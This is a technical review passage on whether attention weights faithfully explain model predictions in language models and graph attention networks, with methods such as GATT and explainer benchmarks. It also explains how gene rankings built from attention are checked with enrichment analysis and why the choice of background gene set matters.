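Bastings and Falippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should use attention to explain predictions. The debate is mostly about which inputs mattered for a prediction, and researchers already had methods designed to identify them, called saliency methods. The simplest take the gradient of the output with respect to each input. A large gradient means that the model is sensitive to the input, but it does not show how much the input's actual value contributed. Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates that contribution. Integrated gradients average the gradient over several steps between a neutral baseline and the real input, which helps when the gradient at the real input is close to zero. Leave-one-out is also a saliency method.

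These methods typically follow the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes a single step inside the model. Attention is easy to extract, but so are gradients, which take one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

Some arguments still favor using attention as an explanation. The survey *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the conclusions so far rest on a few designs and language tasks. Bastings and Filippova themselves point out that attention matters little in text classification, where random weights barely reduce performance, but that a translation model gets substantially worse with uniform weights. They also consider studying what attention does inside a model to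 be a legitimate research goal.

Saliency methods are not a reliable standard either. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for an input to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A low correlation between attention and one saliency method is therefore weak evidence on its own against attention as an explanation. Serrano and Smith's removal test avoids this problem because it measures the model's output directly.

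### How a weight can mislead

The experiments show that attention and influence can come apart. The formulas show why. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a text classifier with a single attention layer, no skip connections and no feed-forward step. With one head, its output is

$$y = \sum_{j} \alpha_j \,(w \cdot v_j)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on word $j$, $v_j$ is its value vector and $w$ contains the parameters of the final layer. Each word contributes the product $\alpha_j (w \cdot v_j)$. The attention weight is only one of the two factors, so it can mislead even in this very simple model.

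An attention weight may not show what a model relied on, because a gene's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. Ranking genes by attention alone can therefore place a gene above one that contributes more. For example, gene A, with an attention weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while gene B, with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

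The example is deliberately extreme. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured the lengths in BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within one head, the length typically varied by about 22 per cent around its average, but in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in GPT-2, another language model, words that receive little attention can have much longer value vectors.

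Some of this variation is systematic. In BERT, more common words tended to have shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06). Common, uninformative words therefore contribute less to the output without receiving less attention. A graph transformer could likewise give hubs short vectors, and they would still top a ranking by incoming attention.

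Attention weights also do not show whether a gene raises or lowers the output, because the softmax produces only positive numbers while $w \cdot v_j$ can be negative. If a positive output means "patient", a gene with a weight of 0.6 and $w \cdot v_j = -2$ lowers the output by 1.2, toward "healthy". A ranking by attention places it beside genes that push the output toward "patient". If $w \cdot v_j$ is zero, the gene has no influence even if its vector is long and its weight is large, so correcting for vector length alone is not enough.

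Lopardo and colleagues also derived how the gradient in their model depends on attention. For one head, with $e_j$ as the input vector of word $j$, it is

$$\nabla_{e_j} y = \alpha_j \left[ W_v^\top w + \frac{w \cdot (v_j - \bar v)}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^\top q \right], \qquad \bar v = \sum_m \alpha_m v_m$$

Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and $q$ is the query of the node used for the prediction. The first term in the brackets describes how changing the word alters its value vector, and the second how it alters the attention weights. The first term is the same for all words. If a word's value vector is close to the average $\bar v$, the second term nearly vanishes and the size of the gradient is proportional to the attention weight. This helps explain why attention and gradients often agree in simple models. Lopardo and colleagues caution that this agreement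 may not hold for deeper ones.

They also analysed LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts, LIME's score for a word is approximately

$$\beta_j \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left[\alpha_j\,(w \cdot v_j) - \alpha_j'\,(w \cdot v_j')\right]$$

where the symbols with a prime belong to the placeholder that replaces a removed word. LIME therefore approximates the difference between the word's contribution and the placeholder's. Its result takes in both factors and can be negative, but it depends on the choice of placeholder. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights alone, even though no method is entirely satisfactory.

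### Paths around attention

Real transformers also have the skip connections and feed-forward steps that the one-layer classifier lacks. Suppose a gene's old vector has length 10 and its attention heads add a vector of length 1. If the model redirected all of this gene's attention but the added vector kept its length, the sum could change by at most 2. A gene that no other gene attends to may therefore still decide the prediction through its own vector. Lopardo and colleagues cite a study in which a transformer reached high accuracy with a nearly random attention pattern in one layer. In another study they cite, a model with uniform attention came close to the best possible loss because its other parts compensated.

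Another problem is that each vector in a deeper layer already mixes information from several nodes. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that attention also becomes more diffuse there, which makes it harder to trace a prediction back to particular inputs.

Two studies measured the effect of this mixing. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the tau between attention and gradients on the film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith compared models that mix information across the whole text, across nearby words only, or not at all. They had to remove fewer items to change a prediction when the model did less mixing. Without any mixing, attention was about as good a guide as the gradient, and sometimes better. These results are perhaps the best evidence for attention weights as explanations, but they come from models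 without the message passing that defines a graph neural network.

Finally, some nodes receive a lot of attention without contributing much. The weights that a node gives must add up to 1 even if no other node holds useful information, so the excess weight has to go somewhere. In BERT, it goes to the separator, a marker at the end of each passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators receive very large attention weights but contribute little, because their value vectors tend to be short where their weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

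In many language models, the start of the text plays the same role and is called an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, encountered it while measuring how attention declines with distance. In one Llama model, attention 100 words back was more than three times as high as attention five words back, because some of the 100-word measurements fell on the start of the text. They had to exclude this distance from their analysis. A gene with the same role in a graph transformer would rank near the top by incoming attention but have almost no effect on the output.

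### Correcting attention with gradients and relevance

Some researchers have tried to make attention weights better explanations by changing how models are trained. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* trained its models to keep the vectors of different words distinct, which raised the correlation between attention and gradients by about 65 per cent on average. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists other changes, such as making attention fall on only a few words. These methods do not help explain a model that has already been trained.

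Others leave the model alone and combine its attention weights with further information. The simplest way is to multiply each weight by its gradient. In the one-layer model of Lopardo and colleagues, the gradient of the output with respect to $\alpha_j$ is $w \cdot v_j$ if one treats the weights as independent numbers. Multiplying it by the weight gives

$$\alpha_j \,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_j} = \alpha_j\,(w \cdot v_j)$$

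which is exactly the contribution of word $j$. The product therefore corrects for both size and sign. If $w \cdot v_j$ is 0.1 for gene A and −5 for gene B, the corrected scores are 0.09 and −0.5. In a deeper model, the gradient also takes the later layers into account, but the result is only an approximation because a gradient describes the effect of small changes. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, ranking by this product was often slightly better than ranking by the gradient alone, and both were far better than attention.

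Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's output and passes it backwards through the layers. At each step, it divides the relevance of a result among the inputs that produced it. In the simplest version, each input's share is proportional to its contribution. If two genes contribute 0.09 and 0.5 to a sum of 0.59, the first receives about 15 per cent of the relevance and the second about 85 per cent. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Feed-forward steps and skip connections have their own rules, so relevance can also flow around attention. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describes several methods that combine attention with relevance propagation. Generic Attention Explainability merges attention gradients with rules for propagating relevance, and Mask-LRP first leaves out heads judged uninformative.

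Mihaila's own method trains a small network to turn BERT's attention weights into importance scores. On three text classification tasks, its scores matched the words people marked as important better than those of thirteen other methods. On social media posts, its F1 score was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best alternative. This comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Mihaila prefers it to removal tests because removal tests have two problems: removing words creates unnatural texts, and a model can often make up for a missing word.

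### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how the field has moved from looking at attention patterns to intervening in the model. On this view, an attention pattern suggests a hypothesis, but only an intervention can test it.

Dangal and Shakya carried out such an intervention on four language models. They increased the attention that punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "of" receive in every head and layer, and confirmed that it rose by 16 to 24 per cent. Two of the models did not get better at using context, a third may have got worse, and the fourth showed small gains and losses that cancelled out. Yet inserting commas between clauses did improve predictions. They conclude that these words and marks matter because of the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive. The evidence is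 limited because they tested the Llama models with only two random seeds each and confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five words. Raising attention in all heads at once may also hide effects that a change in a single head would show.

The best recent result for attention comes from *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces MACS, a method that uses only attention weights. MACS starts from the word the model is about to write. For each input word, it takes the highest weight from any head in each layer, adds a small floor so that no score drops to zero, and multiplies the results across layers. A word therefore scores high only if it receives strong attention in most layers.

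Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama 3.1-8B on 350 questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. They measured how well each method located the answer. To measure faithfulness, they masked words from most to least important and in the reverse order, then compared how well each order preserved the model's response. Higher values are better in both columns.

| Method | Locating the answer | Faithfulness |
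|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan, which alters attention and measures the effect | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP, relevance propagation for transformers | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

MACS and AttnLRP were about equally faithful, and both were far more faithful than rollout. Rollout had done much better than raw attention in Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer model. Lan and colleagues suggest that in a deep model, rollout adds up so many weak paths that the important ones no longer stand out.

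Attention weights can thus match a more complex method if they are combined well, although this result comes from a single model on a task that suits attention. To answer the questions, the model has to find a passage in the text, and it uses attention to retrieve it. MACS also takes the weights of one particular node, keeps the strongest head and looks for consistency across layers. The usual gene score adds up the attention from all nodes, heads and layers, so the MACS result doesn't show whether that score is faithful. Testing this requires removal tests on graph models.

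## Tests of attention as an explanation in graph models

A graph attention network assigns attention weights to edges, so researchers can test the weights directly by weakening one edge and checking whether the prediction changes as much as expected from its weight. Shin and colleagues ran this test on several graph attention networks. Earlier papers on explaining graph networks had mostly used attention as a simple baseline, averaging each edge's weights over the layers. Shin and colleagues compared this average with GATT, their own method of combining the same weights.

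### Following an edge to the target node

GATT starts from the computation tree, which contains everything that feeds into the prediction for one target node. The target is the root. The next level holds the nodes that feed into it in the last layer, which are its neighbours and, because of the self-loop, the target itself. Each further level holds the nodes that feed into the level above, one layer earlier in the network. An edge close to the target can occur several times in the tree. In a two-layer network, an edge one step further away occurs only once.

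In one of their examples, node 27 gives its neighbour 40 a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Information crosses this edge on two routes. In the second layer it goes straight into the prediction, with a weight of 0.25. In the first layer it enters node 27's own vector with a weight of 0.9, but node 27 then gives itself a weight of only 0.25 in the second layer. GATT multiplies the weights along each route and adds the results:

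$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475$$

For a target node $t$ in a network with $L$ layers, the score of the edge over which node $j$ draws on node $i$ is

$$\phi_t(i \to j) = \sum_{m=1}^{L}\left[A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(m+1)}\right]_{tj}\,\alpha^{(m)}_{ji}$$

The last factor is the edge's attention weight in layer $m$. The bracket contains the share of node $j$'s vector that reaches the target through the later layers, and is the identity matrix when $m = L$. GATT uses the same products as an Attention Graph, but keeps the edges separate instead of reducing each path to its two ends.

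The plain average for the edge between nodes 40 and 27 is 0.575. The problem with averaging appears when this edge is compared with one further from node 27. Suppose that node 40 gives node 70, which is not a neighbour of node 27, a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Averaging gives this edge 0.9 and ranks it first. But its second-layer weight affects only node 40's final vector, which is not used in the prediction for node 27. The first-layer weight does reach node 27, at a quarter of its strength, so GATT gives the edge 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and ranks it second.

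### Weakening edges and measuring the change

For the faithfulness test, Shin and colleagues trained networks on seven graphs of academic papers and university web pages. They picked 100 target nodes in each graph and tested every edge that could affect them. They set each edge's raw score to zero before the softmax rather than deleting the edge, because deletion can produce a graph unlike those the model was trained on. They then correlated the resulting fall in the model's confidence with the edge's score.

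This intervention is milder than a deletion, and its strength varies. If a node's three edges have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, setting the first score to zero lowers that edge's weight from 0.67 to 0.21. Setting the third to zero changes nothing, so that edge will look unimportant whatever it contributes. An edge with a negative raw score would gain weight.

The table shows the correlations for two-layer networks with one head on Cora, a graph of 2,708 papers linked by citations. GAT is the original graph attention network. GATv2 and SuperGAT are later versions that compute the raw scores differently.

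| Model | GATT | Plain average | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.847 | 0.176 | −0.006 |
| GATv2 | 0.104 | 0.012 | −0.004 |
| SuperGAT with dot-product attention | 0.166 | 0.033 | 0.002 |

With GAT, whether the attention weights pass the test depends on how one combines them. The result was similar on the other six graphs, where GATT reached 0.69 to 0.88 with two layers and the plain average 0.08 to 0.37. This matters for gene rankings because the usual gene score, like the plain average, gives every layer the same importance.

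The other two rows are much less encouraging. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to a peculiarity of GAT. Its raw score is an increasing function of a sum, with one term for the node that attends and one for the neighbour:

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(a_1 \cdot W h_i + a_2 \cdot W h_j\right)$$

The first term is the same for all neighbours of node $i$, so their order depends only on $a_2 \cdot W h_j$. Neighbours shared by two nodes therefore have the same order for both. This makes the weights more predictable than in GATv2, where the order can change from node to node. The order can also change in a graph transformer, because the query of node $i$ multiplies the key of node $j$. Of the three models, SuperGAT with dot-product attention is the closest to a graph transformer, and its correlation was 0.166.

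GATT did better than the plain average on all three models at a coarser task, predicting whether weakening an edge would change the predicted class. Its AUROC on Cora was 0.976 for GAT, 0.962 for GATv2 and 0.982 for SuperGAT, against 0.725, 0.623 and 0.569 for the plain average. Shin and colleagues consider this the most important measure in practice.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from the learned weights. If every node divides its attention equally among four candidates, including itself, GATT gives a score of 0.31 (0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25) to an edge that ends at the target and 0.06 to an edge one step further away. The nearer edge scores five times as high even though all the weights are equal. Nearer edges usually do matter more, so distance alone could explain some of GATT's success. The baselines did not include GATT with equal weights, which would have separated the effect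 of distance from that of the learned weights. A simplified version of GATT, which adds up an edge's weights wherever it occurs in the tree without multiplying along the route, reached 0.771 on Cora with a two-layer GAT. With three layers it fell to 0.639, while the full method reached 0.862, so multiplying along the route matters more in deeper networks.

A method can also have a high Pearson correlation and still rank many edges poorly. On Arxiv, a graph of 169,343 papers, GATT had a Pearson correlation of 0.779 for a two-layer GAT, but a Kendall's tau of only 0.205. GATT found the few edges with large effects but ordered the rest poorly, much as attention did in the language models.

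Using more attention heads can weaken the correlation. Shin and colleagues averaged the heads before applying GATT. With a three-layer GAT on Pubmed, another citation graph, the correlation fell from 0.849 with one head to 0.598 with eight. It hardly changed for a two-layer GAT on Cora. Many biological models have several heads and layers, so the Pubmed result may be more relevant to them.

### From one node to a whole graph

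A model that diagnoses patients makes one prediction for the whole graph. For such tasks, Shin and colleagues sum GATT's edge scores over all target nodes, just as their model sums the node vectors. They tested the method on MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, and on graphs of contacts between people in a hospital. On MUTAG, GATT predicted changes of class with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.473 for the plain average and 0.494 for random scores. On the hospital graphs, the three values were 0.601, 0.574 and 0.491, so GATT's advantage over the plain average nearly disappeared.

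Adding up the scores of all edges through which other genes draw on gene $i$ turns this into a gene score. For two layers with one head, it is

$$s_i = s_i^{(2)} + \sum_j s_j^{(2)}\,\alpha_{ji}^{(1)}$$

where $s_i^{(2)}$ is the gene's incoming attention in the second layer. The usual score adds the incoming attention of both layers without the factor $s_j^{(2)}$. It therefore treats first-layer attention from a gene that everyone ignores later the same as attention from a gene that the second layer relies on heavily.

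The correction does not remove the advantage of hubs. In the earlier example of a hub with four leaves and no self-loops, the usual score is 8 for the hub and 0.5 for an average leaf, a sixteenfold gap. The corrected score is 5 for the hub and 1.25 for a leaf, a fourfold gap. Shin and colleagues tested only edge scores, so their results do not show whether this gene score would be faithful.

### Graphs with a planted explanation

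Weakening edges shows how a model responds, but not what the correct explanation is. Artificial graphs can provide a correct explanation because their designers choose the rule that determines the labels. In the Infection benchmark, some of 5,000 randomly connected nodes are infected, and the model has to predict how far each of the others is from the nearest infected node. The correct explanation is the path between the two. BA-Shapes attaches 80 house-shaped groups of five nodes to a base graph of 300 nodes. The model has to predict whether a node is in the top, middle or bottom of a house, and the correct explanation is the edges of that house.

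Shin and colleagues compared GATT with several methods that do not use attention. GNNExplainer searches for a small set of edges that preserves the prediction. PGExplainer trains a second network to pick such edges. FastDnX trains a simpler copy of the model and explains the copy. The table gives the AUROC for separating the planted edges from the others in a three-layer GATv2.

| Method | Infection | BA-Shapes |
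|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.863 | 0.962 |
| Plain average of attention | 0.472 | 0.788 |
| Gradient | 0.771 | 0.963 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.785 | 0.523 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.761 | 0.932 |
| PGExplainer | 0.818 | 0.500 |
| FastDnX | 0.506 | 0.992 |
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.498 |

On Infection, the plain average of the attention weights did slightly worse than chance, while GATT, using the same weights, did better than every other method. Someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that this model's attention explains nothing. Most of the other methods were also unreliable. For example, FastDnX did best on BA-Shapes but no better than chance on Infection.

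Infection is the more convincing of the two benchmarks. The model classified 99.9 per cent of the test nodes correctly, and it can compute a node's distance from an infected node only from information passed along the edges. In BA-Shapes, the input already contains each node's degree, so the model may not need every edge of a house. Shin and colleagues noticed that GATT tends to favour the edges closest to the target even within a house. The benchmark cannot show whether the model does not use the other edges or GATT scores them too low.

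### What dense attention looks like

Shin and colleagues left graph transformers out of their study because others had already analysed transformers extensively. They explain that a dense graph transformer needs a different approach because each node draws on every other node in every layer, so all edges occur equally often and closeness to the target is uninformative. A sparse graph transformer keeps the computation tree of a graph attention network, but GATT's formula does not cover its skip connections and feed-forward steps.

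El and colleagues did study graph transformers, but with a different aim. Their Attention Graphs describe where information can flow in a trained model. When they kept about as many of the largest attention weights as the input graph has edges, attention with a distance bias matched the input graph far better than dense attention did. On Cora, the input graph fills about 0.14 per cent of all possible positions, so picking positions at random would give an F1 score of about 0.14 per cent. The dense model with one layer and one head scored 0.13 per cent, so its strongest attention weights matched the citations no better than a random selection.

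In the dense models, a few nodes received high attention from nearly all the others. El and colleagues call them reference nodes and suggest that the model classifies a node by comparing it with them. In a dense model of a gene network, such nodes would rank highest by incoming attention, whatever their degree. Dense attention removes the advantage that sparse normalisation gives hubs, but it does not ensure that incoming attention reflects importance.

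Attention sinks, which absorb weight without contributing much, would produce the same pattern. One could tell the two apart by replacing the value vectors of the reference nodes with an average vector while keeping the attention weights fixed. This should change many predictions if the model compares other nodes with the reference nodes, but few if they are sinks. El and colleagues did not perform such ablations. In their introduction, they describe certain nodes as "disproportionately influencing predictions across the graph", but they measured the attention these nodes receive, not their effect on the output.

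The models with a distance bias, by contrast, often gave most of their attention to the node itself, particularly with two layers. They were still about as accurate as the dense models on three small graphs of university web pages. With one layer and one head on the Wisconsin pages, accuracy was 80 per cent with the bias and 81 per cent without it, but the F1 score for recovering the input graph was 58 per cent with the bias and 1.5 per cent without it. El and colleagues conclude that models can perform similarly while using different algorithms.

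However, the evidence for equal performance is weak. Two of the three graphs have only 183 pages each, which leaves about 55 for testing, so one page changes the accuracy by almost two percentage points. On Cora, which is much larger, the models differed clearly in performance as well as in attention patterns. The dense model reached 69 per cent accuracy and the biased one 85 per cent.

The study also tested only small models, all of them on node classification. El and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying attention matrices may miss nonlinear interactions between layers, and that merging heads may oversimplify what the model does.

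*Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that comes closer to changing the attention alone. It replaced the part of a GATv2 that computes raw scores with a simulated quantum circuit and left the rest of the message passing unchanged. The two models predicted about equally well which molecules inhibit BACE1, an enzyme that experimental Alzheimer's drugs target. Their AUROCs were 0.828 and 0.821, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. For a series of related inhibitors, however, their attributions highlighted different parts of the molecules. Lin and colleagues report that several of the quantum model's attributions agree with published findings on which chemical changes increase activity, which is evidence that the attributions are plausible but not that they are faithful to the model.

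### Molecules with known rules

Many tests of graph explainers use molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are edges. In 2020, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues introduced tasks in which a model predicts whether a molecule contains a particular combination of chemical groups, such as a fluoride and a carbonyl. The atoms of those groups serve as the correct explanation. This was more realistic than attaching artificial houses to a graph, but the model could still have learned a shortcut. If an explanation missed the carbonyl group, nobody could tell whether the explainer had failed or the model had never used the group. The study also included averaged attention as a baseline, the same form that did badly in the tests of GATT.

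Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, tried to reduce this uncertainty. They took 50,000 real molecules and defined seven tasks, from detecting a boron atom to counting rings. They checked whether their best model, a graph network without attention, used the intended atoms. When they replaced the boron atoms with carbon, the F1 score for detecting boron fell from 99.8 per cent to zero. For PAINS, a large collection of patterns that cause false alarms in drug screening, the score fell only from 94 to 40 per cent, so the model had probably learned something else as well for that task.

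The benchmark also includes molecules without the pattern. No atom should stand out in these, so an explainer passes if its scores contain no outliers. Integrated gradients ranked the right atoms highly when a pattern was present, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but passed for only 39 per cent of the molecules without one. PGMExplainer, which fits a statistical model to the effects of many small changes, passed for 98 per cent but had an AUROC of 0.76. The same problem would occur in a gene network if the explanation for a healthy person still highlighted a handful of genes. A gene ranking always has a top ten, so a reader cannot tell from the list alone that the model found no sign of disease.

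Proszewska and colleagues did not include raw attention among the 16 methods they compared, but they did train a GAT on all seven tasks. It detected single atoms almost perfectly, but its F1 score for indole, a pattern of two joined rings, was 67 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the best model. Because the GAT had not learned the indole rule properly, a faithful explanation of it could not be expected to recover that rule reliably. Across models, explanation quality rose with prediction quality on the ring-counting task (a correlation of 0.93) but not on the detection of single atoms. A poor match between an explanation and known biology could likewise be due to either the explanation or the model.

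### Networks built by hand

One can know for certain what a model relies on by setting its weights by hand instead of training it. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, did this for 14 graph networks, each of which detects one chemical pattern. A message between two atoms is the product of three numbers, which depend on the sender, the receiver and the bond. If any of these does not fit the pattern, the message is zero. Several such layers work like a logical circuit. Each network classified millions of real molecules without error.

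Explainers then have to find the atoms that belong to the pattern. Matuszek and colleagues built each network with two final steps. One takes the strongest detection in the molecule, which can be any positive number, and the other limits the output to values between 0 and 1. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 14 networks.

| Explainer | Strongest detection | Limited output |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
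| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two of the best-known explanation methods for graph networks, did barely better than chance on a benchmark of hand-built networks. None of these networks uses attention, so the results don't test attention weights directly. They do show that disagreement with a popular explainer is poor evidence against attention weights. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank explainers, because the networks are unusual and the scores don't indicate how often the same failures occur in trained networks. The benchmark is more useful for diagnosing why an explainer fails.

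The gradient fails with the capped output because the output is already at its maximum of 1. Slightly changing an atom no longer affects the output, so every atom gets a gradient of zero, even those whose removal would sharply lower the output. The same problem can occur in a disease model that is almost certain about a patient. Integrated gradients largely avoid this problem.

PGExplainer scores an edge from the final vectors of the two atoms it joins. In the hand-built networks, most of these vectors are zero by the last layer, because the information has moved to one central atom. PGExplainer then receives the same input for many relevant and irrelevant edges, so it gives them the same score. Trained graph networks can have a related problem called oversmoothing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors of different nodes nearly identical. Matuszek and colleagues suspect that this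 would hurt PGExplainer as well.

GNNExplainer's difficulty seems to be the search. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 random combinations of settings on a single molecule with one of the simplest patterns, and none produced a correct explanation.

Integrated gradients can also mislead, because they give no credit to an input that equals the baseline, which is usually zero. In an extra network that detects fluorine together with a carbonyl group, Matuszek and colleagues represented oxygen by a vector of zeros. The network needs the oxygen atom, but integrated gradients gave it no credit, and none of the 9,999 explanations was perfect. Many gene expression models standardise their inputs so that zero means average activity. With a baseline of zero, a gene at exactly its average level would get no credit, even if a higher or lower level would change the prediction.

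The explanation can also change when the decision rule stays the same. Matuszek and colleagues built a second network for a pattern that integrated gradients had explained perfectly. This network applies the same rule but passes redundant information between neighbouring atoms for several layers. Integrated gradients then assigned some credit to irrelevant atoms, and only 7.6 per cent of the explanations were perfect. The average AUROC was still 0.97, so a high average does not mean that most explanations are perfect.

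### When a missing edge matters

All the methods so far attribute a prediction to nodes and edges that are present, but sometimes a prediction depends on an edge that is absent. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *ATEX-CF*, give the example of a model that approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections in a social network. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the model rejects her. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Methods that only delete edges cannot find one for Alice, because deleting edges leaves her with fewer connections, whereas adding one edge would get the loan approved.

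Sparse attention also cannot show that a prediction depends on a missing connection. Alice's attention weights describe how the model divides its attention among her three connections, and they add up to 1 whether she has three or four. No weight can represent the fourth connection she lacks. Many real interactions are still missing from protein interaction networks, and a prediction for a gene could depend on one of these gaps.

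Zhang and colleagues therefore search for edges to add as well as edges to delete. They borrow candidates from adversarial attacks, which are methods for fooling a model with as few changes as possible. To keep the changes realistic, they penalise large relative changes in a node's degree:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i \frac{|\text{new degree}_i - \text{old degree}_i|}{1 + \text{old degree}_i}$$

The penalty for connecting Alice to someone with three connections is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, but for someone with 99 it is only ¼ + 1/100 = 0.26. A second penalty, on changes in how tightly a node's neighbours are connected to each other, may partly offset this difference. But the degree penalty alone favours attaching new edges to hubs, so a counterfactual explanation of a gene network could favour the same genes as incoming attention.

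## How enrichment analysis tests a gene ranking

Enrichment analysis takes sets of genes from a database, each linked by biologists to the same pathway or disease, and tests whether the genes in a set are nearer the top of the ranking than expected by chance.

### Where gene sets come from

A gene set is a list of genes that share some property, such as a role in cell division. The main databases compile these lists in different ways.

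The Gene Ontology (GO) is a vocabulary of terms for what a gene's product does, which biological process it contributes to and where in the cell it works. Curators read published experiments and attach terms to genes, along with a code for the type of evidence. Computer programs add many more annotations, for instance by copying a term from a similar gene in another species. The terms form a hierarchy, and a gene with a narrow term also counts under every broader term above it. One group of genes can therefore make a dozen related terms significant at once.

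KEGG's curators draw its pathway maps by hand from the literature. Some maps show normal processes and others show diseases, including the Alzheimer's map that Teji and colleagues used to test NETRA. Reactome is built from biochemical reactions. Biologists describe each reaction, cite the evidence for it and link it to others to form pathways. A gene belongs to a pathway if its product takes part in one of the pathway's reactions.

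The Molecular Signatures Database (MSigDB) collects gene sets from many sources in one format. Genes in the same set may not share a function, because the sets are defined in different ways. *Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues, 2005) introduced the first version, with 1,325 sets. Of these, 472 came from eight curated pathway databases, and 50 came from experiments that exposed cells to chemicals or genetic changes. Another 319 grouped genes by chromosome or part of a chromosome, 57 by shared regulatory sequence, and 427 by similarity in expression to a cancer-related gene.

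The choice of database limits what a test can find. *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora, 2024) reports that in the June 2024 release of MSigDB, KEGG covered 2,727 genes and GO covered 19,428. A gene outside KEGG cannot contribute to a KEGG result, however much attention it receives. *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* (Schuster de Oliveira, Giron dos Santos and Feltes, 2026) notes that KEGG's sets are also larger on average than those of GO or Reactome, and that larger sets are more likely to come out as enriched. The database version also matters. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026) notes that the copy of KEGG in MSigDB has not changed since 2010, although other copies receive regular updates.

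### Over-representation analysis

Over-representation analysis needs a short list of genes, so the researcher first cuts the ranking at some point, for example after the top 100. The test then counts how many of the selected genes belong to the gene set and calculates how often a random selection of the same size would do at least as well. Suppose the background contains $N$ genes, $K$ of them in the gene set. If the researcher selects $n$ genes and $k$ of those are in the set, the hypergeometric distribution gives the p-value:

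$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{x=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to draw $n$ genes from the background. The numerator is the number of draws that contain exactly $x$ members of the gene set. On average, a random draw contains $nK/N$ members of the set.

For example, suppose a pathway contains 200 of the 10,000 background genes, and 10 of the 100 top-ranked genes belong to it. If those 100 genes were drawn at random, we would expect $100 \times 200/10{,}000 = 2$ of them to be in the pathway. The probability of drawing 10 or more would be about 1 in 34,000.

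Now suppose the graph contained only 2,000 genes, 150 of them from this pathway. The other 8,000 genes could not have reached the top 100 because the model gave them no attention weights. The expected overlap rises to 7.5, and the pathway no longer appears enriched.

| | Background of 10,000 | Background of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway genes in the background | 200 | 150 |
| Selected genes | 100 | 100 |
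| Selected pathway genes | 10 | 10 |
| Expected by chance | 2 | 7.5 |
| Observed divided by expected | 5 | 1.3 |
| p-value | 0.00003 | 0.21 |

Both columns use the same gene list. The first column shows apparent enrichment because 7.5 per cent of the genes chosen for the graph belong to the pathway, compared with 2 per cent of the larger background. The graph's genes were chosen before the model computed any attention weights.

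The right background is the set of genes that could have been selected. In an experiment that measures gene activity, these are the genes the experiment detected. For an attention ranking, they are the genes in the graph. Schuster de Oliveira and colleagues accept the whole genome as a convenient background when no coherent one is available, such as for groups of genes found in an interaction network. A graph transformer has a fixed list of nodes, so this exception does not apply to it.

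The effect can be as large on real data as in the example. Bora and colleagues analysed an experiment on leukaemia cells and found 207 significant Reactome pathways with the detected genes as background. Using all annotated genes instead added 601 false positives. When they tested random gene lists against the wrong background, some gene sets, including sets related to cancer, were significant in all 100 simulations.

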